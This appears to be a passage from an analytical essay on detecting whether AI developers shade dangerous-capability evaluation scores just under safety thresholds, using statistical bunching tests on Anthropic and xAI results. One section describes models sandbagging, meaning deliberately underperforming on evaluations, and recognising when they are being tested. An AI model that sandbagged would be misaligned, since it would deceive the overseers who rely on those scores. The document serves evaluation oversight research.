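Suppose the threshold is 50 and weak testing makes results fall short of a model's true level by ten points on average. A model with a true level of 70 has an 86% chance of scoring 50 or higher, but a model at 55 has only a 39% chance, so the developer would usually miss it. Results would still spread smoothly across the threshold, because the shortfall doesn't depend on where the threshold is.

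Actual shortfalls can be very large. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued in June 2025 that developers reported capabilities "substantially—sometimes massively" below the true ones. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, whereas METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research evaluation, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

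If RE-Bench had a threshold of 0.5, METR's result for Sonnet 3.6 would have been just over it and Anthropic's would have been 0.29 below it. Few readers would suspect shading from a margin that wide, and many would find it reassuring. A developer could also weaken its elicitation only after seeing a score over the threshold. That would leave a gap just above the threshold but no cluster just below it, because the lowered scores would fall far below.

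Anthropic warned that its RE-Bench scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman accepts that there may be a good reason but wants the company to state it. He also points out that Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts at AI research tasks and later allowed one.

Anthropic describes more effort in biology. For the weapons-related tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used a version without safeguards where one was available, gave it tools, revised prompts after studying failures and took the best of several answers. But on a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when counting only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic prefers the average here because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. This argument is good for biology questions that are hard to check, but weaker for AI research tasks, where a user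 can often run each program and keep the one that works best.

### Testing a different version of the model

A score also depends on whether the developer tests the model before or after adding safety measures. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), published by the research group FAR.AI, argues that developers should report both scores. The first shows what someone could do with a stolen or jailbroken model, and the second shows whether the safety measures work.

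They found that OpenAI had reported both for its model o1. Anthropic had reported capabilities only for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safety measures in place. Meta said, with little detail, that Llama 3.1 gave attackers no meaningful help with weapons.

A model can be over a threshold for knowledge but under one for compliance. Bowen and colleagues asked four models chemistry questions that were harmless enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote them as dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests, but o1 complied with fewer than 15%. For illustration, they set arbitrary thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which put o1 at least ten points over the knowledge threshold and more than five points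 under the compliance threshold. A developer that published only the compliance rate would show a comfortable margin without having lowered any score, and there would be no reason to expect that margin to be narrow.

Removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. On one long virology task, the final versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than the versions Anthropic had tested without safeguards. An outsider therefore can't correct for the choice of version by assuming that the untested one would have scored higher.

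### Thresholds that the developer writes

Firms can't move the zero-profit threshold, but an AI developer sets its own safety threshold and can do so after seeing the score, as xAI may have done with Grok 4. If a model scores 43%, the margin is minus one point with a limit of 44% and minus 17 with a limit of 60%. A developer that set its limits after seeing the scores would have no reason to choose a suspiciously narrow margin. If it always set the limit ten points above its latest score, the margins would cluster at minus ten, and a test centred on zero would miss them.

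Thresholds based on outside measurements are harder for a developer to fit to its own results. Anthropic's threshold of 22.1% for virology questions with images is the average score of human experts, as measured by SecureBio, which created the test. But the developer still decides how to use a human comparison. On its 33 bioweapons knowledge questions, Anthropic required a model to match or beat experts on more than 80%. Opus 4 beat them on 17 (52%), which Anthropic described as well below the threshold of concern.

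Stein-Perlman calls both this threshold and the one for the bioweapons acquisition trial "absurd". More broadly, he complains that Anthropic mostly doesn't explain what its thresholds mean or which tests decide the outcome. He makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, whose Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI said its models could not solve such challenges well enough to be dangerous, but it didn't say what score would count as dangerous.

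Hubinger, an Anthropic employee writing in his own name, disputed a claim about the company's ASL-4 thresholds, saying that its policy specifies them clearly and that Anthropic tested Opus 4 against them before release. The policy does define them, but in words rather than numbers. For creative biology, one of the ASL-4 tests, Anthropic says it is unclear what score should count as passing.

Critics can misread a threshold too. Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of ignoring its rule on autonomy. The original policy defined early signs of autonomous replication as success on half of a set of tasks, and Anthropic later described half of five example tasks as a "yellow line", an early warning. Stein-Perlman thought the policy had made this score binding. He later withdrew the accusation, concluding that the policy was ambiguous and had not made that commitment. Anthropic also acknowledged an ambiguity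 when it replaced the example tasks. An analyst who can't tell whether a number is a limit or a warning can't be sure which margin to calculate.

Developers can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after the first version. The 2026 rewrite may have weakened some of Anthropic's incentives to stay under a threshold, but not all of them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds.

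### Training until the score is low enough

A developer that wants a dishonesty rate below 50% can keep training the model and measuring the rate until it gets there. Suppose each round lowers the rate by four points. A model that starts at 63% goes to 59%, 55%, 51% and finally 47%. A model that starts at 58% finishes at 46%. Every model that starts above the limit ends up between 46% and 50%, a tighter cluster than retrying produced in the table.

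Training the model further only when its score is too high leaves an edge at the limit, just as retrying does. But training may actually make the model more honest. If the training questions are very similar to the test, the score may fall further than the dishonesty that users encounter. Outsiders could check for this by asking the model new questions, but they couldn't tell from the published scores.

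This innocent explanation is more plausible for tests of behaviour, such as xAI's dishonesty scores, than for tests of general ability. Developers want their models to be good at programming and research, so they have little reason to train those skills down to a threshold. Dangerous knowledge falls in between, because a developer might deliberately remove it.

### Models that underperform on purpose

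A model might also lower its own score by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that researchers have already demonstrated models doing this, although people often think of sandbagging as something developers would do to get a better result from an outside tester. A developer whose model sandbagged might report the score in good faith.

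A model could produce a cluster just under a threshold only if it had learned where the threshold was and could control its score closely. A model that had learned only that high scores lead to restrictions might answer badly throughout, and its score could fall anywhere. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists more direct signs that a model is lowering its score, such as correct reasoning followed by a deliberately wrong answer, or uneven results on equally difficult tasks. Finding these signs requires the model's individual answers, which a histogram of final scores does not include.

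In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. But Redwood Research, an AI safety group, considers existing tests of whether models can act covertly to be weak, because models probably recognise the tests and might underperform on purpose, and because the testers may not have drawn out the models' full ability.

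*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends comparing several elicitation methods and watching how dangerous-capability scores change as models grow. Outsiders can attempt a rough version of the scaling check with published scores. A score that rose steadily over several releases and then stalled just under its threshold would be worth investigating, although the cause could be the model, the developer or the test.

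### How honest reporting can produce the same picture

Coarse scores can put more results on one side of a threshold even when developers report honestly. On a test with 20 questions, the possible scores around the middle are 45%, 50% and 55%. If the rule is "50% or less", two of these are safe and one is not, so honest results will land on the safe side twice as often as on the unsafe side if all three are equally likely. If the rule is "below 50%", the imbalance reverses and could hide real shading. Rounding can have a similar effect, because a score of 50.4% becomes safe under the "50% or less" rule if the developer rounds it to 50%.

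Retiring tests can create a much stronger pattern. Suppose a developer's scores on one evaluation rise from 22% to 32%, 42% and 52% over four releases, against a threshold of 50%. The developer decides that the test can't rule out danger once a model has crossed the threshold, so it retires the test and doesn't report the 52%. The three published scores are accurate, and all are below the threshold.

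Suppose the developer retires five evaluations without publishing a score above any of their thresholds, and scores on each had been rising by ten points per release. Each evaluation supplies one score within ten points below its threshold and none above. The count is five to none, and the binomial test gives a p-value of 0.031, even though the developer has not shaded any results. If it had published the first score above each threshold before retiring the tests, the count would have been five to five.

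Partial omission has a weaker version of the same effect. If developers published every result below a threshold but only half of those above it, the density would halve at the threshold, and McCrary's θ would be ln 0.5, or −0.69. Elliott and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, their tests can't distinguish p-hacking from selective publication. They recommend treating a positive result as evidence of at least one of the two.

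Anthropic mostly avoided this problem with its first suite of AI research tests, because it published the scores that crossed the thresholds before it discontinued the suite. It has been less consistent with saturated tests, on which models already score too high for the result to be informative. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic called Sonnet 3.7's results on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic used LAB-Bench again and reported that these models scored below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier judgement.

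A report's format can also affect the test. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic states that both new models beat the expert average on the virology questions with images, but it shows their scores only in a chart, not in the text. An analyst who collected only the numbers in the text would miss two results on the unsafe side.

Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and scores for weapons tests because they are sensitive, though it shares its full assessment with outside partners that test its models before release. Secrecy is reasonable for information that could help an attacker. But if the more alarming results are also the more sensitive ones, the published scores will make the models look safer than the full results would, and the public can't tell by how much.

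## Could so few models and scores support the test?

The published AI scores are too few for McCrary's test and barely enough for the binomial test, which only counts the scores on each side of a threshold. xAI and Anthropic have published 67 scores with a numeric threshold, from ten models. Dechow and colleagues used 47,847 annual company results, and Burgstahler and Chuk used about 150,000. Bugni and Canay used samples of 1,000 and 5,000 to compare density tests in simulations. The calculations on AI scores below are illustrations, some from published numbers and some from invented ones.

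These totals exaggerate the difference, because the evidence for bunching comes from observations near the threshold. Dechow and colleagues had 2,443 profits or losses of less than 1% of market value, while 23 of the 67 AI scores are within 10% of their thresholds. Dechow and colleagues therefore had about 700 times as many observations in total, but only about 100 times as many near the threshold.

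They could also have found a gap that large in a much smaller sample. Small profits made up 67% of those 2,443 results, and a binomial test on about 50 nearby firms would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a share that high. The larger samples mattered more for the later checks on what caused the gap.

### How large a jump could McCrary's test detect?

Suppose we have 50 scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the threshold in the middle and a bandwidth of 0.2. The density is 1 on both sides, so McCrary's formula gives a standard error of √[(1/(50 × 0.2)) · 4.8 · (1 + 1)], or 0.98. To be significant at the 5% level, the log difference θ has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 1.92, which means the density on one side would have to be about seven times the density on the other.

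Even this is optimistic, because the standard error of 0.98 assumes equal densities on both sides of the threshold. The standard error grows when either estimated density is low. If shading moves scores across the threshold without changing the total number nearby, a seven-to-one ratio gives densities of 1.75 and 0.25. The standard error is then 1.48, and θ is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

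A more uneven split barely helps. With 50 scores, the ratio of θ to its standard error peaks at about 1.35, when one side is eleven times as dense as the other, and then falls, so the test could not reach significance however much shading had occurred. The test would need at least 105 scores for any split to be significant. Even a one-sided test would need about 330 for an 80% chance of detecting a density three times as high on the safe side. These figures are rough because they rely on a normal approximation that is poor in small samples.

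The problem is worse if the threshold is far from the typical score. In another version of Bugni and Canay's shading simulation, again with 1,000 observations, the centre of the bell curve was two standard deviations below the threshold. At the 10% significance level, the three tests rejected a smooth density about as often with manipulation as without it:

| Test | No manipulation | With manipulation |
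|---|---|---|
| Bugni and Canay | 8% | 12% |
| McCrary | 11% | 12% |
| Cattaneo and colleagues | 8% | 8% |

A developer that sets its limit well above its models' usual scores would create this situation. Using more observations from further away doesn't solve the problem. When Bugni and Canay set their test to use the nearest 75 observations in this simulation, it gave a false positive 99.8% of the time, because the density was so steep that most of the 75 were on the same side of the cutoff.

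Their formula normally prevents this by using fewer observations. For 50 scores from a bell curve centred on the threshold, its first step would give about 13 observations. If the threshold were two standard deviations from the centre, that step would give one, which is too few for their test to reach significance.

Short evaluations also limit the bunching test because they allow few distinct scores. Cattaneo and Titiunik explain that when scores can take only certain values, the effective number of observations for methods that fit a curve is the number of distinct values, not the number of people or firms. They are discussing regression discontinuity estimates, but McCrary's test also fits lines to data on each side of a threshold. If 1,000 models took Anthropic's 33-question bioweapons test, they could produce at most 34 different scores.

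### How many nearby scores does the binomial test need?

The binomial test needs far fewer scores because it doesn't estimate the shape of the density. Suppose honest scores near a threshold are equally likely to fall on either side, and developers move half of the scores that would have landed just over it to just under it. The share just under the threshold then rises from 50% to 75%. Under the usual normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 23 nearby scores to detect this shift with 80% power.

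With 23 scores, the result is significant if at least 16 are safe, and the exact power is 80.4%. With 24 scores, 17 have to be safe and the power falls to 77%. With 25, 18 have to be safe and the power falls to 73%. Power stays above 80% from 28 scores onwards. Bugni and Canay's procedure includes a step that avoids numbers like 24 and 25 by searching for a better one nearby.

| Nearby scores | Safe scores needed | Power if developers shade half of the scores just over | Power if they shade one in five |
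|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 24% | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 24% | 5% |
| 13 | 10 | 58% | 17% |
| 23 | 16 | 80% | 24% |
| 50 | 32 | 97% | 34% |
| 100 | 59 | Over 99% | 62% |

Shading one score in five raises the share of nearby scores on the safe side of the threshold to only 60%, and detecting that shift with 80% power takes about 150 nearby scores. The shading rates of 50% and 20% are arbitrary, but assuming them is better than using the effect found in the data. Cattaneo and Titiunik warn that power calculations based on observed effects are often unreliable, and prefer to calculate how large an effect would have to be for the study to detect it.

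The total number of scores required depends on what share fall near a threshold. If one in ten does, getting 23 nearby scores takes about 230 in all. The xAI and Anthropic scores are more concentrated, with about one in three within 10% of the threshold and about one in seven within 5%. A wider window includes more scores, but also more that nobody would have had a reason to shade.

Those two companies supply 23 scores within 10% of a threshold. Twelve are on the safe side and eleven on the unsafe side, so the one-sided p-value is 0.5. If the 23 scores were independent, and the companies had shaded half of the scores that would have landed just over a threshold, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting it.

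### Scores that repeat each other

The scores aren't independent, and statisticians use the design effect to calculate how much information this costs. Suppose each model supplies m scores and any two scores from the same model have a correlation of ρ, where zero means that they are unrelated and one means that they always agree. The design effect is

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

and the effective sample size is the number of scores divided by it. If 100 nearby scores come from 10 models, m is 10. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 100 scores are worth about 18 independent ones.

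Running more evaluations on the same models soon adds little information. If each of the ten models supplied 50 nearby scores, the 500 scores would carry as much information as 19.6 independent ones, and further tests could never raise that number above 20. Testing more models helps much more. If 50 models supplied two scores each, the 100 scores would carry as much information as 67 independent ones.

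The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but the published scores allow a rough check. Correlation matters for the binomial test if it makes two nearby scores tend to fall on the same side of their thresholds. The 23 scores include 53 pairs from the same model, and in 24 of these pairs both scores fall on the same side. That is slightly under half, about what chance would produce, so this check shows no sign of such a tendency within a model.

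Different models do seem to get similar results on the same test. Of the 15 pairs of nearby scores on the same test, 12 agree, which implies a correlation of about 0.6. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both fell just short on the hard software problems, and both just passed the second suite of AI research tasks. Grouping the scores by test and allowing for the uneven group sizes gives a design effect of about 1.8, so the 23 scores carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The power to detect shading of half the scores just over a limit is then 58%, not 80%.

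This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 15 pairs. It also leaves out a wider dependence among all of a company's scores. Shading is the company's decision, so a company that shades one score may well shade others. All 67 scores come from two companies, a very small sample for any conclusion about how AI developers behave.

*Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* (Fitzgerald, 2025), a later version of his work on density tests, adds a bootstrap method that allows for related observations. This makes the standard errors more accurate, but resampling can't make up for having too few companies.

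### The cost of trying several windows and scales

Each company's scores could reasonably be counted in at least six ways, and every extra count adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction is a simple protection that divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six tests and an overall level of 5%, each p-value has to be below 0.83%.

On that standard, a unanimous result needs at least seven nearby scores instead of five, and 80% power requires about 39 instead of 23. The correction is too strict here, because a ten-point window contains every score in a five-point window and the two results tend to agree. An analyst can avoid most of the increase by committing to one window and one scale before collecting the scores. But choosing them isn't easy, and Cattaneo and colleagues describe the choice of bandwidth as a problem for all smoothing-based tests of this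 kind.

Using several evaluations raises a related problem. Crippa (2024), in *Manipulation Test for Multidimensional RDD*, studies it for rules that combine several thresholds. In his main example, Brazilian towns received 50% more money for a health programme if they had fewer than 30,000 inhabitants and scored below 0.70 on a development index. xAI's 2025 framework likewise required a model to meet two limits.

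Many researchers test each threshold separately without correcting for the number of tests, which produces too many false alarms. Others convert the scores to a single distance from the boundary, much as we convert AI scores to margins. Crippa shows that the result then depends on the units, and that opposite shifts can cancel out. In one of his simulations of 2,000 observations, people raised one score to qualify for a programme and lowered another to avoid it. The distance test rejected a smooth density no more often than its false alarm rate, however much manipulation he added. Rescaling both scores to equal variance didn't help, and in another simulation it reduced the test's power.

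Crippa's alternative measures the jump in density at each threshold separately, divides it by its standard error, and sums the squares. This works well when people manipulate all the scores, because the evidence from each threshold adds up and opposite shifts can't cancel. But each threshold needs enough observations for its own density estimate. His smallest simulated sample had 500 observations, while no single evaluation in Anthropic's cards has more than five scores. So an analyst of AI scores has to pool the margins, despite that method's known faults.

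### What would a clean result be worth?

A test that finds no significant jump may have had too little data. *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* (Fitzgerald, 2024) shows that this is a problem even in published economics. Fitzgerald ran 45 density tests on data from 36 publications, and in over 44% of them he could not rule out a 50% upward jump at the cutoff. To bring that share below 5%, he would have had to treat a 350% jump as practically zero.

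Fitzgerald recommends reversing the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the largest jump that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In McCrary's test, this means checking whether the whole range θ ± 1.645 standard errors lies within the chosen limits.

Even if the 50 evenly spread scores gave a θ of exactly zero, the cleanest possible result, the standard error of 0.98 would give a range from −1.61 to 1.61. The density on the safe side could then be anything from a fifth to five times the density on the unsafe side. To rule out a 50% jump, we would need about 790 scores, even if θ were again exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of ruling it out when there is no jump, we would need about 2,500.

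The binomial result for xAI and Anthropic is more informative. If the 23 scores were independent, 12 safe scores would rule out a true safe share above about 70%, at 95% confidence. Treating them as 13 independent scores raises that limit to about 78%. If honest scores would split evenly between the two sides of a threshold, this is evidence that the two companies did not shade more than about half of the scores that would have landed just over one. But it does not rule out that they shaded one in five. It is also not evidence against shading that moved scores well below the threshold, or weak elicitation that lowered all of them.

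Fitzgerald also points out that, under the conventional test, people who want a clean result benefit from imprecise data. Dropping observations at random makes a statistically significant jump less likely, even if the estimated jump becomes larger. An AI developer that wanted to pass the test could publish fewer scores. A reversed test removes that incentive, because a developer with little data could not show that its scores were free of a large jump.

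### Where could more scores come from?

Developers could publish the result of every evaluation they run on every checkpoint, or saved version, of a model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an idea of how many results that might be. Its example developer runs lighter evaluations each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or giving more teams access to it. It also does a full assessment before release and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable model on the market.

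If a model took eight tests with thresholds at each of ten such checkpoints, it would supply 80 scores instead of eight, but most of the increase would be repetition. If scores from different checkpoints on the same test had a correlation of 0.8, ten of them would provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent scores.

A record of evaluation runs would be more useful for checking the developer's choices directly. An outsider could use it to see whether the developer had stopped testing after the first score under a limit, or had reported an early checkpoint when a later one scored higher. This would work for a single model, without a histogram. The record would have to include every run, since a developer could otherwise try a test informally and record only the attempts it liked.

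METR based its example mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and to a lesser extent on sources such as California's Senate Bill 53, but warns that the example may not comply fully with either. The developer in the example commits to keeping detailed records and publishing summaries of its framework and model reports, but it could do both without publishing any checkpoint's score. The example also mentions model reports that a developer gives the EU AI Office, so regulators may find it easier than the public to collect scores from several companies.

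Pooling scores from more developers would also help if most of them behaved the same way. Suppose that twelve developers each supplied the same number of nearby scores, and one of them shaded half of its scores that would have landed just over the threshold. The safe share in the pooled data would rise from 50% to only 52%, and detecting that with 80% power would take about 3,600 nearby scores. Testing that developer alone would take only 23, but those could take years to collect. A significant result in the pooled data also wouldn't identify the developer responsible. And the analyst would have to assume that being 10% below one company's threshold means much the same as being 10% below another's, which is doubtful when one company's test measures lying and the other's measures virology.

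Shared thresholds would remove some of that doubt. METR's example includes a threshold for cyber attacks, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If twelve developers each released two models a year, they would supply 24 scores a year for this threshold. If a third of those scores were near it, collecting 23 such scores would take about three years. By then, most new models might have passed the threshold.

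A threshold is also more useful if the developer sets it before seeing any scores. Cattaneo and Titiunik similarly require that the score, the cutoff and the rule linking them in a regression discontinuity study exist beforehand. In METR's example, the developer always defines at least one risk tier beyond its models' current capabilities. That tier would meet this condition if it had a numerical threshold and the developer did not change it. But METR notes that the EU code does not prescribe these tier definitions, and developers are free to choose others, so they could continue to define their thresholds in words.

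### Repeating the evaluations

An outside evaluator who repeated a developer's tests could learn more from fewer scores. Suppose the evaluator repeats 20 evaluations on the same model, and the developer's score is lower in 15 of them. If both testers were equally thorough, either score would be equally likely to be lower, and the developer's would be lower in 15 or more evaluations only 2% of the time.

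Repeating the tests makes all 20 comparisons usable, whether or not the scores are near a threshold. In a bunching test on the same 20 scores, only seven might be close enough to a threshold to use, and all seven would have to be on the safe side to give a significant result. Repeating the tests can also reveal weak elicitation, and it doesn't require a numeric threshold, so it would work for developers without one, such as OpenAI and Google.

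The size of the differences adds information. Suppose the developer's score minus the evaluator's varies from test to test with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. If the average difference over 20 tests were zero, the evaluator could rule out, with 95% confidence, that the developer typically understated its scores by more than about three points. By contrast, McCrary's test with 50 scores couldn't rule out a fivefold jump even if it estimated no jump at all.

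A significant difference still wouldn't prove shading. The outside evaluator might simply be better at drawing out a model's abilities, as METR seems to have been with Claude Sonnet 3.6. That advantage would affect all 20 comparisons, so they wouldn't be fully independent evidence about the developer. It would be better to spread the tests over several models and evaluators. Someone other than the developer should also choose the tests at random, because an evaluator who rechecked only the most suspicious scores would tend to find them too low.

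The pattern of differences could help separate shading from general weakness. Suppose ten of the 20 evaluations had results around or above the threshold and the other ten had results well below it. If the developer's figure was lower in all ten of the first group but only five of the second, the developer's scores were low mainly where a higher score could have reached the threshold. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The evaluator should sort the evaluations by the average of the two scores, not by its own. Otherwise, the scores that chance had raised most would fall in the first group, and the developer's figures there would look low even if both testers were equally good.

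This kind of check depends on access that outside testers often lack. In METR's example, independent evaluators get access to a model's most capable versions, including ones with minimal safety measures, and to its reasoning, unless the model qualifies as no riskier than an earlier one. Some checks need much less access. Because the questions in MASK are public, outsiders could repeat xAI's dishonesty tests on any of the models still available, as long as they used the same system prompt and grading.
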